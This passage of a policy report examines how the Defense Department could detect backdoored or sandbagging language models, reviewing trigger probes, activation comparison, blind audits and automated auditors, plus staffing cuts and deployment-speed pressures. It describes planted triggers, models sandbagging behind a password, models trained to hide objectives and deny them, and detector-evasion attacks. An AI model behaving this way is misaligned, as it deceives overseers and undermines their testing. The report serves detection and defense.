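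In both experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to collect examples for building the detector. The results are encouraging because the triggers left clear traces in the activations, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't collect the same examples.

Probes that don't require the trigger are more useful. Researchers have built them from general pairs of contrasting statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with AUCs above 0.99. It cautions that they may not work on other model families, or on backdoors that an attacker has trained to fool a known probe.

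This kind of probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing it beforehand. On GenAI.mil, it could check every prompt that users send, including prompts no tester would think of. For a closed model, the vendor or hosting company would have to run it.

How well a probe for misbehavior would protect the convoy planner depends on how the fault arose. If someone deliberately trained the model to give the 940th low estimates, its activations might resemble those of a model doing something it shouldn't. If the model has merely learned the wrong truck for the 940th, it computes the low estimate the same way it computes correct ones, and the probe has nothing to detect.

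### Triggers made of meanings

A trigger based on meaning has no fixed words to reconstruct. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to locate such triggers by comparing the suspect model with a public model that the tester assumes is clean. The method needs the suspect model's weights, but the public model can come from a different model family.

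First, the tester runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations. The tester then fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce them. Since the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The tester then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ. The differences should be greatest for prompts with the trigger, and also fairly large for prompts on related subjects. If several odd prompts near the top of the list are about the same subject, the tester can search that subject for the trigger.

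The researchers planted four backdoors in a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen. One responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Another made the model favor redistribution of wealth, but only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Neither condition is suspicious by itself, and an attacker might want a similar backdoor in a model on GenAI.mil.

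They then ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how well the top ten matched the backdoor, on a scale where a perfect list scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.74 and the federal one 0.32. The exact trigger for the first, enthusiasm for Harry Potter, stood out from ordinary prompts by about 200 standard deviations, compared with seven for the federal combination. The method also worked on backdoors that other researchers had planted, and an attack designed to evade it succeeded only when the attack also weakened the backdoor.

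These results depend on the set including prompts related to the triggers. An AI model given no information about the backdoors wrote most of the prompts to cover ordinary requests, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for Army transport groups, so the Department would need to add prompts from its own work. The method also gives a ranking of prompts, not a pass or fail result. Even a clean model has a top ten, so someone has to decide whether those prompts indicate a backdoor.

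Microsoft's scanner relies on a backdoored model having memorized its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for this memorization in a model they had backdoored, and found only weak evidence of it. Their own method could amplify this evidence, so the two methods may work better together.

Testers could compare a model with its own earlier version. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. This method would help the Department with frequent updates, because a vendor could show what changed between two versions of Gemini. But if someone had poisoned the original training data, both versions would have the same backdoor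 and the comparison would not reveal it.

### Blind audits by people

In a blind audit, one team plants a behavior in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

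This is good evidence that access helps, but four teams are a small sample. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it's unclear how much the weights alone would have helped. The teams also examined only one model, and they had reason to think something was wrong with it, so the experiment didn't measure false positives.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder version that included clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

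A group of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, probe activations and compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one of the two sandbagging models and labeled all three clean models as sandbagging. Guessing would have given two or three correct answers on average.

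Transcripts misled the auditors because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. Probes worked better, correctly indicating deception in one of the two models. But double negatives also produced positive results, and the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust.

The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, though they still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes also improved the clean models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

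A tester who only wants a model's best performance doesn't need that proof and could apply the training to every model. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers as a short-term measure. The approach doesn't apply directly to the convoy planner, because a correct example would have to involve the 940th.

The British auditors had an easier task than the Department's testers in one respect. The sandbagging models performed badly by default, so the auditors could see the bad behavior and only had to recognize it, whereas the convoy planner behaves well by default. The auditors' task was harder in another respect, because their opponents had designed the clean models to look as if they were sandbagging, which a vendor has no reason to do.

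### Automated auditors

People can't replay an auditing game because they already know the answer. To compare tools fairly, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human players. Their benchmark contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others are conditional, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked.

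The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

The most helpful tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts at once. One had the target continue raw text without chat formatting, which raised the success rate to 58 percent. Another had the target write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered the behavior through ordinary conversation, but many of the users the model invented claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

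Like Microsoft's scanner, these tools draw out traces of the training data, so their success depends on how someone planted the behavior. The raw-text tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and then had the more thorough training against confessing, the average success rate across the tools was 22 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

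Tools that read the model's activations helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Banerjee and Aarne argue that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors and that white-box methods often can. Their argument conflicts with this result less than it seems to, because most of the behaviors in AuditBench can come up in a conversation on the right subject, whereas even a long conversation is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that waits for a secret string.

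The best prompting tools also require more control than a chat page allows. Commercial services usually add the chat formatting themselves, so a tester can't ask the model for raw text or make it write the user's lines. The Department could ask vendors to give its testers this access, which would be a much smaller concession than handing over the weights.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of the raw-text tool, the agent never used it. In other cases, a tool produced the right clue and the agent misread it. For example, one model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A summary described this directly, but the agent concluded that the model was flattering the user. A stronger agent would probably make fewer such mistakes, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger than Haiku 4.5.

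Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so it can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. With ten guesses per model, the agent would name ten suspected behaviors for every model on GenAI.mil, and someone would have to check them all.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the Department runs a detector on 100 models, one of which is compromised. The detector catches 90 percent of compromised models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, which would be a respectable result for any method in this section. On average, it will flag 0.9 compromised models and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 clean ones, for a total of about six. The chance that a flagged model is compromised is therefore 0.9 / 5.85, or about 15 percent.

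A test that raises no alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a model is compromised from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, as in the crowd example. These numbers depend heavily on the starting estimate. If only one model in 1,000 is compromised, less than 2 percent of alarms are correct.

Officials could reject all six flagged models, but they would lose about five good ones. Investigating all six would take one person about seven weeks at the British auditors' rate of 48 hours per model.

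A second detector could narrow the list of flagged models. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 77 percent of the models that both detectors flagged would be compromised. But if both detectors mistake the same accidental shortcuts for backdoors, they will flag the same clean models, and the second detector will add little.

Where they work, trigger scanners also have a practical advantage over detectors that report only a score. When a scanner proposes a trigger, officials can check it in minutes by running the model with and without it, so false positives take much less work to rule out. With only a score, officials would have to investigate the entire model.

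The problem is worse for a monitor that scores every prompt. If GenAI.mil receives a million prompts a day and a probe wrongly flags one clean prompt in 1,000, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, while perhaps ten prompts a day mention the 940th.

### Whether the tools reached the Department's testers

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. In their chapter on TrojAI's impact, they name no Defense Department test office that has adopted the program's detectors. However, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a Department-funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, helped evaluate the detectors and carried out the study of unreliable backdoors.

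The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, provides the clearest link between a research program and the CDAO's testers. It helped fund the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software that the CDAO's HEART library draws on, though the toolbox's method for finding backdoors doesn't suit commercial chatbots. In 2025 DARPA also began a program called SABER to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and assess how well they withstand the attacks. Such a team could show how easily an enemy might deceive or poison a system, but it would need different methods to find out whether someone had already done so.

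DARPA's newest effort, *AI Forge*, addresses hidden behavior more directly. The June 2026 research agenda invites university teams to propose projects and offers them access to frontier models and computing power. The National Science Foundation and CAISI are partners. The agenda came partly out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

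DARPA accepts in the agenda that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of internet-scale training data. It asks for training methods that limit the influence of suspect data, and for behavior tests sensitive enough to detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned text. It also asks for "diff testing" between versions of a model, which could build on comparisons of activations, and for ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. These are the right problems for the Department's testers, but the research has yet to be done, and the agenda doesn't assign any test office to use the results.

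The Department could begin testing its open models before that research is done. Its testers can already get the weights, so they could use Microsoft's method or compare each model with a clean one. They could also plant backdoors in copies of the models to measure how often each method works at that size. For Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the vendors would have to run the tests or give the testers more access.

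## Staff, time and authority to test

The two offices best placed to run those tests are understaffed. Meanwhile, the Department has set a faster pace for adopting new models and given officials more power to waive its testing rules.

### DOT&E after the May 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He gave officials seven days to issue layoff notices and end the office's contracts for outside staff, though DOT&E could ask for some contractors back after 60 days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

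The office had 94 people at the time, 82 civilians and 12 military, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order left 46, including one senior executive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). The magazine reported that the office also had 100 to 200 contractors, so it probably lost more contractors than civilian and military staff. Many of the contractors worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) or MITRE, nonprofits that run federally funded research centers.

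The Pentagon said the order would return DOT&E to the oversight role that Congress intended and show more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the magazine that the office added value but was burdensome, and that scaling back its expanded scope might make some sense. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, worried that the services' own test agencies might lack the clout to get faults fixed.

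GAO counted authorized civilian positions instead of people and found a steeper drop, from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Figures for the original staff differ, but by any of them the civilian staff at the start of 2026 was roughly 45 to 64 percent smaller than before the order. DOT&E's oversight list shrank by only about a third, so the office went from about one authorized civilian position for every two programs to one for every four.

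The cuts were uneven. According to GAO's table, the cyber assessment program fell from ten positions to five, then recovered to nine. The land-warfare group, which would presumably oversee a tool for planning Army convoys, fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. DOT&E also eliminated its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would have been an obvious group to carry out the office's plan to extend its AI test manual to chatbots.

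The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap in their expertise. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when the IDA contract stopped, because IDA manages the data. Cuts to secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee, which matters more as frontier models move onto classified networks. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

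The staffing records are good evidence of how many positions the office has, but not of how well the remaining people work. The officers know their workload firsthand, but they were describing cuts to their own office. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, and Military Times notes that GAO confirmed no such case. That is weak reassurance in the first year, because an undocumented shortfall would be missing from the records too. The audit covered weapons oversight in general, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining officers could test a language model.

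Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the reorganization's effects. DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Congress had given DOT&E 60 days from the enactment of the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganization affected testing, but DOT&E had not done so by May.

### The CDAO's empty posts and silent council

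The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which ran the bias bounties, was short of staff. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of GAO's October report. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

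The Department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The services and agencies do most of the work of applying the guidance, but the division's three people are supposed to supply them with expertise. That is at least 126 uses per person. In April 2026, CDAO records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI as unfinished.

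The components also had a council for sharing information, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Department awarded its $200 million contracts to four frontier AI companies. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop again.

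A council like this could help find conditional behavior. If the Army noticed one unit running short of fuel and the Marines noticed another, each service might blame local conditions, but officials who compared the two cases might suspect the planner.

GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. The projects included tools to identify targets and process surveillance, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Department's Responsible AI principles. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any.

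Two of the comments are directly relevant to hidden triggers. A Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where a trigger such as an operation's code name would be most likely to appear. An Air Force respondent complained that companies weren't transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models, so the lack of access was already a problem.

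As GAO said, ten cases can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, four positive answers out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent across the Department. The answers are also self-reported, so an office that has identified no risks may have a safe system or may not have looked. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo and aren't a formal instruction.

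Other GAO reviews suggest that the Department has trouble building up expertise. GAO found that the Department didn't require its offices to collect lessons from buying AI, such as useful contract terms on data rights or testing. If one program persuaded a vendor to let testers see a model's activations, the next program might not hear about it. As of GAO's last update in September 2025, the Department also hadn't finished defining and identifying its AI workforce, so it may not know how many of its people could run a white-box audit.

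GAO's October report recommended that the Department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after GAO published them.

### A 30-day target and a board to remove barriers

Hegseth wrote in the Department's January 9 AI strategy memo that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

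The memo directs the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the Department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Read strictly, this requires only that the Department be able to deploy new models that quickly, but the memo also makes the 30-day target a primary criterion for choosing models. The other primary criterion is objectivity, and the CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for it. Giving testers a model's weights would not help a vendor on either criterion.

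Hegseth also listed test and evaluation as an area with "blockers" to eliminate. He told Under Secretary Michael to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Department now treats barriers in testing and similar areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

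The board can't waive Section 1533, which requires an assessment of every major AI system by 2028. Manual 5000.101 is not a statute, so the board could presumably waive its requirements for training data, unseen test cases and monitoring. The memo doesn't explain how the waiver power applies to rules issued by DOT&E, which doesn't report to Michael. It also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not know which tests a program skipped.

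The strategy also affects what officials have reason to measure. The CDAO must track how quickly the main AI projects deploy and update their systems, how much people use those systems, and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission measures. An AI planner with a dormant backdoor could do well on all of these measures until someone used the trigger.

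President Trump gave testing more prominence in a June memorandum to the heads of the national security agencies. Its provisions on assurance, or making sure that AI works as intended, call for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," as Kane and Chaudhry quote them. According to a summary from Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, agencies must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that neither vendors nor enemies can shut down, degrade or alter a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The summary also lists rigorous testing throughout.

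These words cover a backdoor in principle, because an enemy who used one to corrupt fuel estimates would be degrading a fielded system. But a contract can't guarantee protection against a backdoor if the vendor doesn't know that someone poisoned its training data. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum names no office to do the work and directs no money to it. The memorandum also repeats the demand for deployment within about a month.

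### The case for moving fast

Delay causes harm that a test report doesn't show. If a new model would help staff plan better routes, they use worse ones for every month spent testing it. In a war, people could die as a result. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, report that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. An opponent who adopted such tools a year earlier would have a large advantage.

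An older model isn't necessarily safer. Hegseth wrote that frontier models become smarter and more robust every day. In Anthropic's simulated PyPI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as two newer models. If the department had been using Mythos 5 and spent six months testing the newer models, it would have kept using the more harmful one during that time.

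Users also find faults that testers miss. The strategy calls for collecting feedback from operators within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users will mention nearly every unit in the armed forces in their prompts, which no test team is likely to do.

One of the best arguments for fielding models quickly is that current tests are so bad at finding rare triggers. If there is a 1 percent chance that a model contains a backdoor, and a three-month audit would catch 40 percent of backdoors, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6 percent. That is a small gain for going three months without a much better model.

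Even people who want more testing agree that the old system was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry say the Department's removal of barriers was long overdue. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policies so that weapons would reach troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network that under Michael his office can concentrate on delivering AI and no longer has to run its own business office.

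### What the critics answer

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has mapped how it fails, and then stop using it. The opposite danger is that people will defer too readily to articulate, precise answers. This second danger is more serious for hidden triggers, because outputs like the convoy planner's low estimates are precise and fluent.

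Users may not find faults that appear only under rare triggers, because they report only what looks wrong to them. They also can't report a trigger that an enemy is saving for a war.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a comment on government-contracts law, objects that deciding when to waive a requirement takes judgment, and that the Department has given officials more discretion while losing the acquisition staff needed to exercise it. A good waiver decision depends on someone knowing what the skipped test would have found. DOT&E's officers were already struggling with programs outside their expertise.

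The strategy's central claim, that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, is also hard to check. Officials would need estimates of both risks, but the memo requires measurements only of speed, use and effects on missions. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Department also missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects and said nothing about their status.

The need for speed is a convincing reason to skip long tests that find little, but not to skip quick ones. Swapping every Army unit's name into a planning prompt takes about a day of computing and would catch the convoy fault if the testers had the script ready.

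### What testers could do in 30 days

The published audits allow a rough estimate of how many models one person could test in 30 days. The British auditors who looked for sandbagging spent 48 person-hours per model. A full-time auditor works about 170 hours in 30 calendar days, enough for three or four models at that pace. If each of the eight companies with agreements for classified networks released a new model every three months, two or three would arrive each month, and one person could spend 48 hours on each.

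In those hours, the British auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, even though they specialized in this work and had the models' weights. Doubling the hours might not help much, because the auditors lacked a method that could reliably distinguish a sandbagging model from a clean one.

Computing power rarely limits this kind of testing. At a million prompts a day, testers could collect in less than an hour as many answers as CrowdStrike did from DeepSeek-R1. But before CrowdStrike could run its test, someone had to think of mentioning Tibet in a programming task.

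Testers can do most of the slow work before a model comes out. They can write military prompts, measure a detector's error rates on open models and negotiate access with vendors months in advance. A permanent team that had done this work could learn a good deal in 30 days, whereas a team that began on the day of release would probably spend most of the month preparing. The 30-day target also does not prevent vendors from giving testers a model before its public release, and the CDAO could ask for this when it arranges deliveries.

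Operational tests are harder to speed up, because they need trained users and a realistic exercise. The services can't schedule a new logistics exercise every time Google updates Gemini, but they could add a short test of the latest model to exercises they have already planned, and test more thoroughly whenever a model gets a new role, such as acting as an agent inside a command system.

### Money and outside experts

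The largest proposal, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), is for a new AI Security Office to run a $250 million pilot aimed at "sleeper agents." Red teams would try to plant hidden behavior by attacking how leading AI companies select their training data and train their models afterward. Blue teams, the defenders, would assess existing tools for preventing this and identify what is missing. Congress could then expand the program to several billion dollars.

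The pilot is modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a government red team probed military networks and civilian infrastructure. The exercise exposed security holes and poor coordination, and led to the task force that later grew into US Cyber Command. The secretaries of defense and commerce would choose the new office's director. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80 percent of its money on outside companies and research groups.

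IFP argues that AI companies are too busy competing to solve the problem, that nonprofits are too small, and that TrojAI had the right goal but too little money and too few links to the leading developers. This fits TrojAI's record, since the program tested only fairly small language models. But IFP goes too far in writing that there are no known strategies for detecting or preventing such attacks, since several detectors can find a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed sentence.

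The pilot would cost less than Hegseth expected to save each year by shrinking DOT&E. Hiring staff might be harder than funding the pilot, since IFP itself says that top talent is spread too thinly across the AI companies. A new office would also have to compete with the CDAO for testers. As IFP describes it, the office would have no authority to keep a suspect model off GenAI.mil.

Banerjee and Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, emphasize access more, because they expect black-box tests to miss even basic backdoors. The Department may find access easier to buy than expertise. It could make access for testers a third primary criterion in its contracts and accept less than the full weights. A vendor might run the Department's detector on its own computers, or let testers see next-token probabilities and send prompts without chat formatting.

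Federally funded research centers could supply some of the expertise. They don't sell AI models, and they are used to handling companies' secrets and classified data. One of them, the Software Engineering Institute, has already helped evaluate TrojAI's detectors. LaPlante said of the specialists at IDA and MITRE that "these are people you can't just grab off the street." Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote in a letter that the 2026 defense act requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, including contracts with such centers, and argued that the Department isn't meeting this requirement.

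The two months of disrupted data access show the risk of relying on one outside center. GAO asked whether the Department needs its own test-data repository. For language models, the repository would need to keep the prompts, the answers, the exact model version and the detectors, so that another team could take over if a contract ended.

### Testing the testers

Blind proficiency testing would show whether the testers can find a trigger, which adding money and staff would not. Some forensic laboratories use it to check their own work. A quality manager prepares evidence with a known answer, such as a fingerprint from a known person, and submits it as an ordinary case. The examiners don't know which case is the test, so the result shows how well they do in routine casework.

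The Department could do the same with models. A separate team, perhaps at a federally funded research center, would prepare 20 rigged and 20 harmless models, the same mix that could measure a crowd's detection rate. It would fine-tune the harmless ones too, so that testers couldn't identify the rigged ones just by seeing which had been altered. The models would arrive over a year or two, disguised as routine updates. Testing all 40 at 48 hours each would take 1,920 hours, or about one person's working year.

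If the testers caught 12 of the 20 rigged models, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, because 20 is a small sample. The department would still know far more than anyone does now, and each further round would narrow the range.

The rigged models should vary in difficulty. Some might respond to a unit's name, others to a combination of two conditions, and a few should imitate an accident, with a fault learned from a handful of outdated documents. Scores for each type would be more useful than one average, which wouldn't show that a team had caught every fixed phrase but missed every trigger based on meaning. The separate team would also need new triggers for each round, or testers would learn to look for the old ones.

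Secrecy is the hardest part to arrange. Testers who suspect that a model is rigged may search it more carefully than usual, and their score would then overstate how well they normally do. A few officials outside the test team would need to know which models are rigged and block them from real users whatever the testers concluded. Testers could also tell an altered open model from Gemini, so testing the process for closed models would require Google to make a rigged version of its own product, which it might refuse to do. Without Google's help, officials would have to guess how well results from open models carry over to larger closed ones.

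DOT&E would be a good sponsor because it answers to the Secretary and Congress rather than to the official in charge of adopting AI quickly. It would need few people of its own if a research center built the models. The Department's main AI projects already report their deployment speed to Michael and the deputy secretary every month. Those reports could include the testers' latest detection rate.
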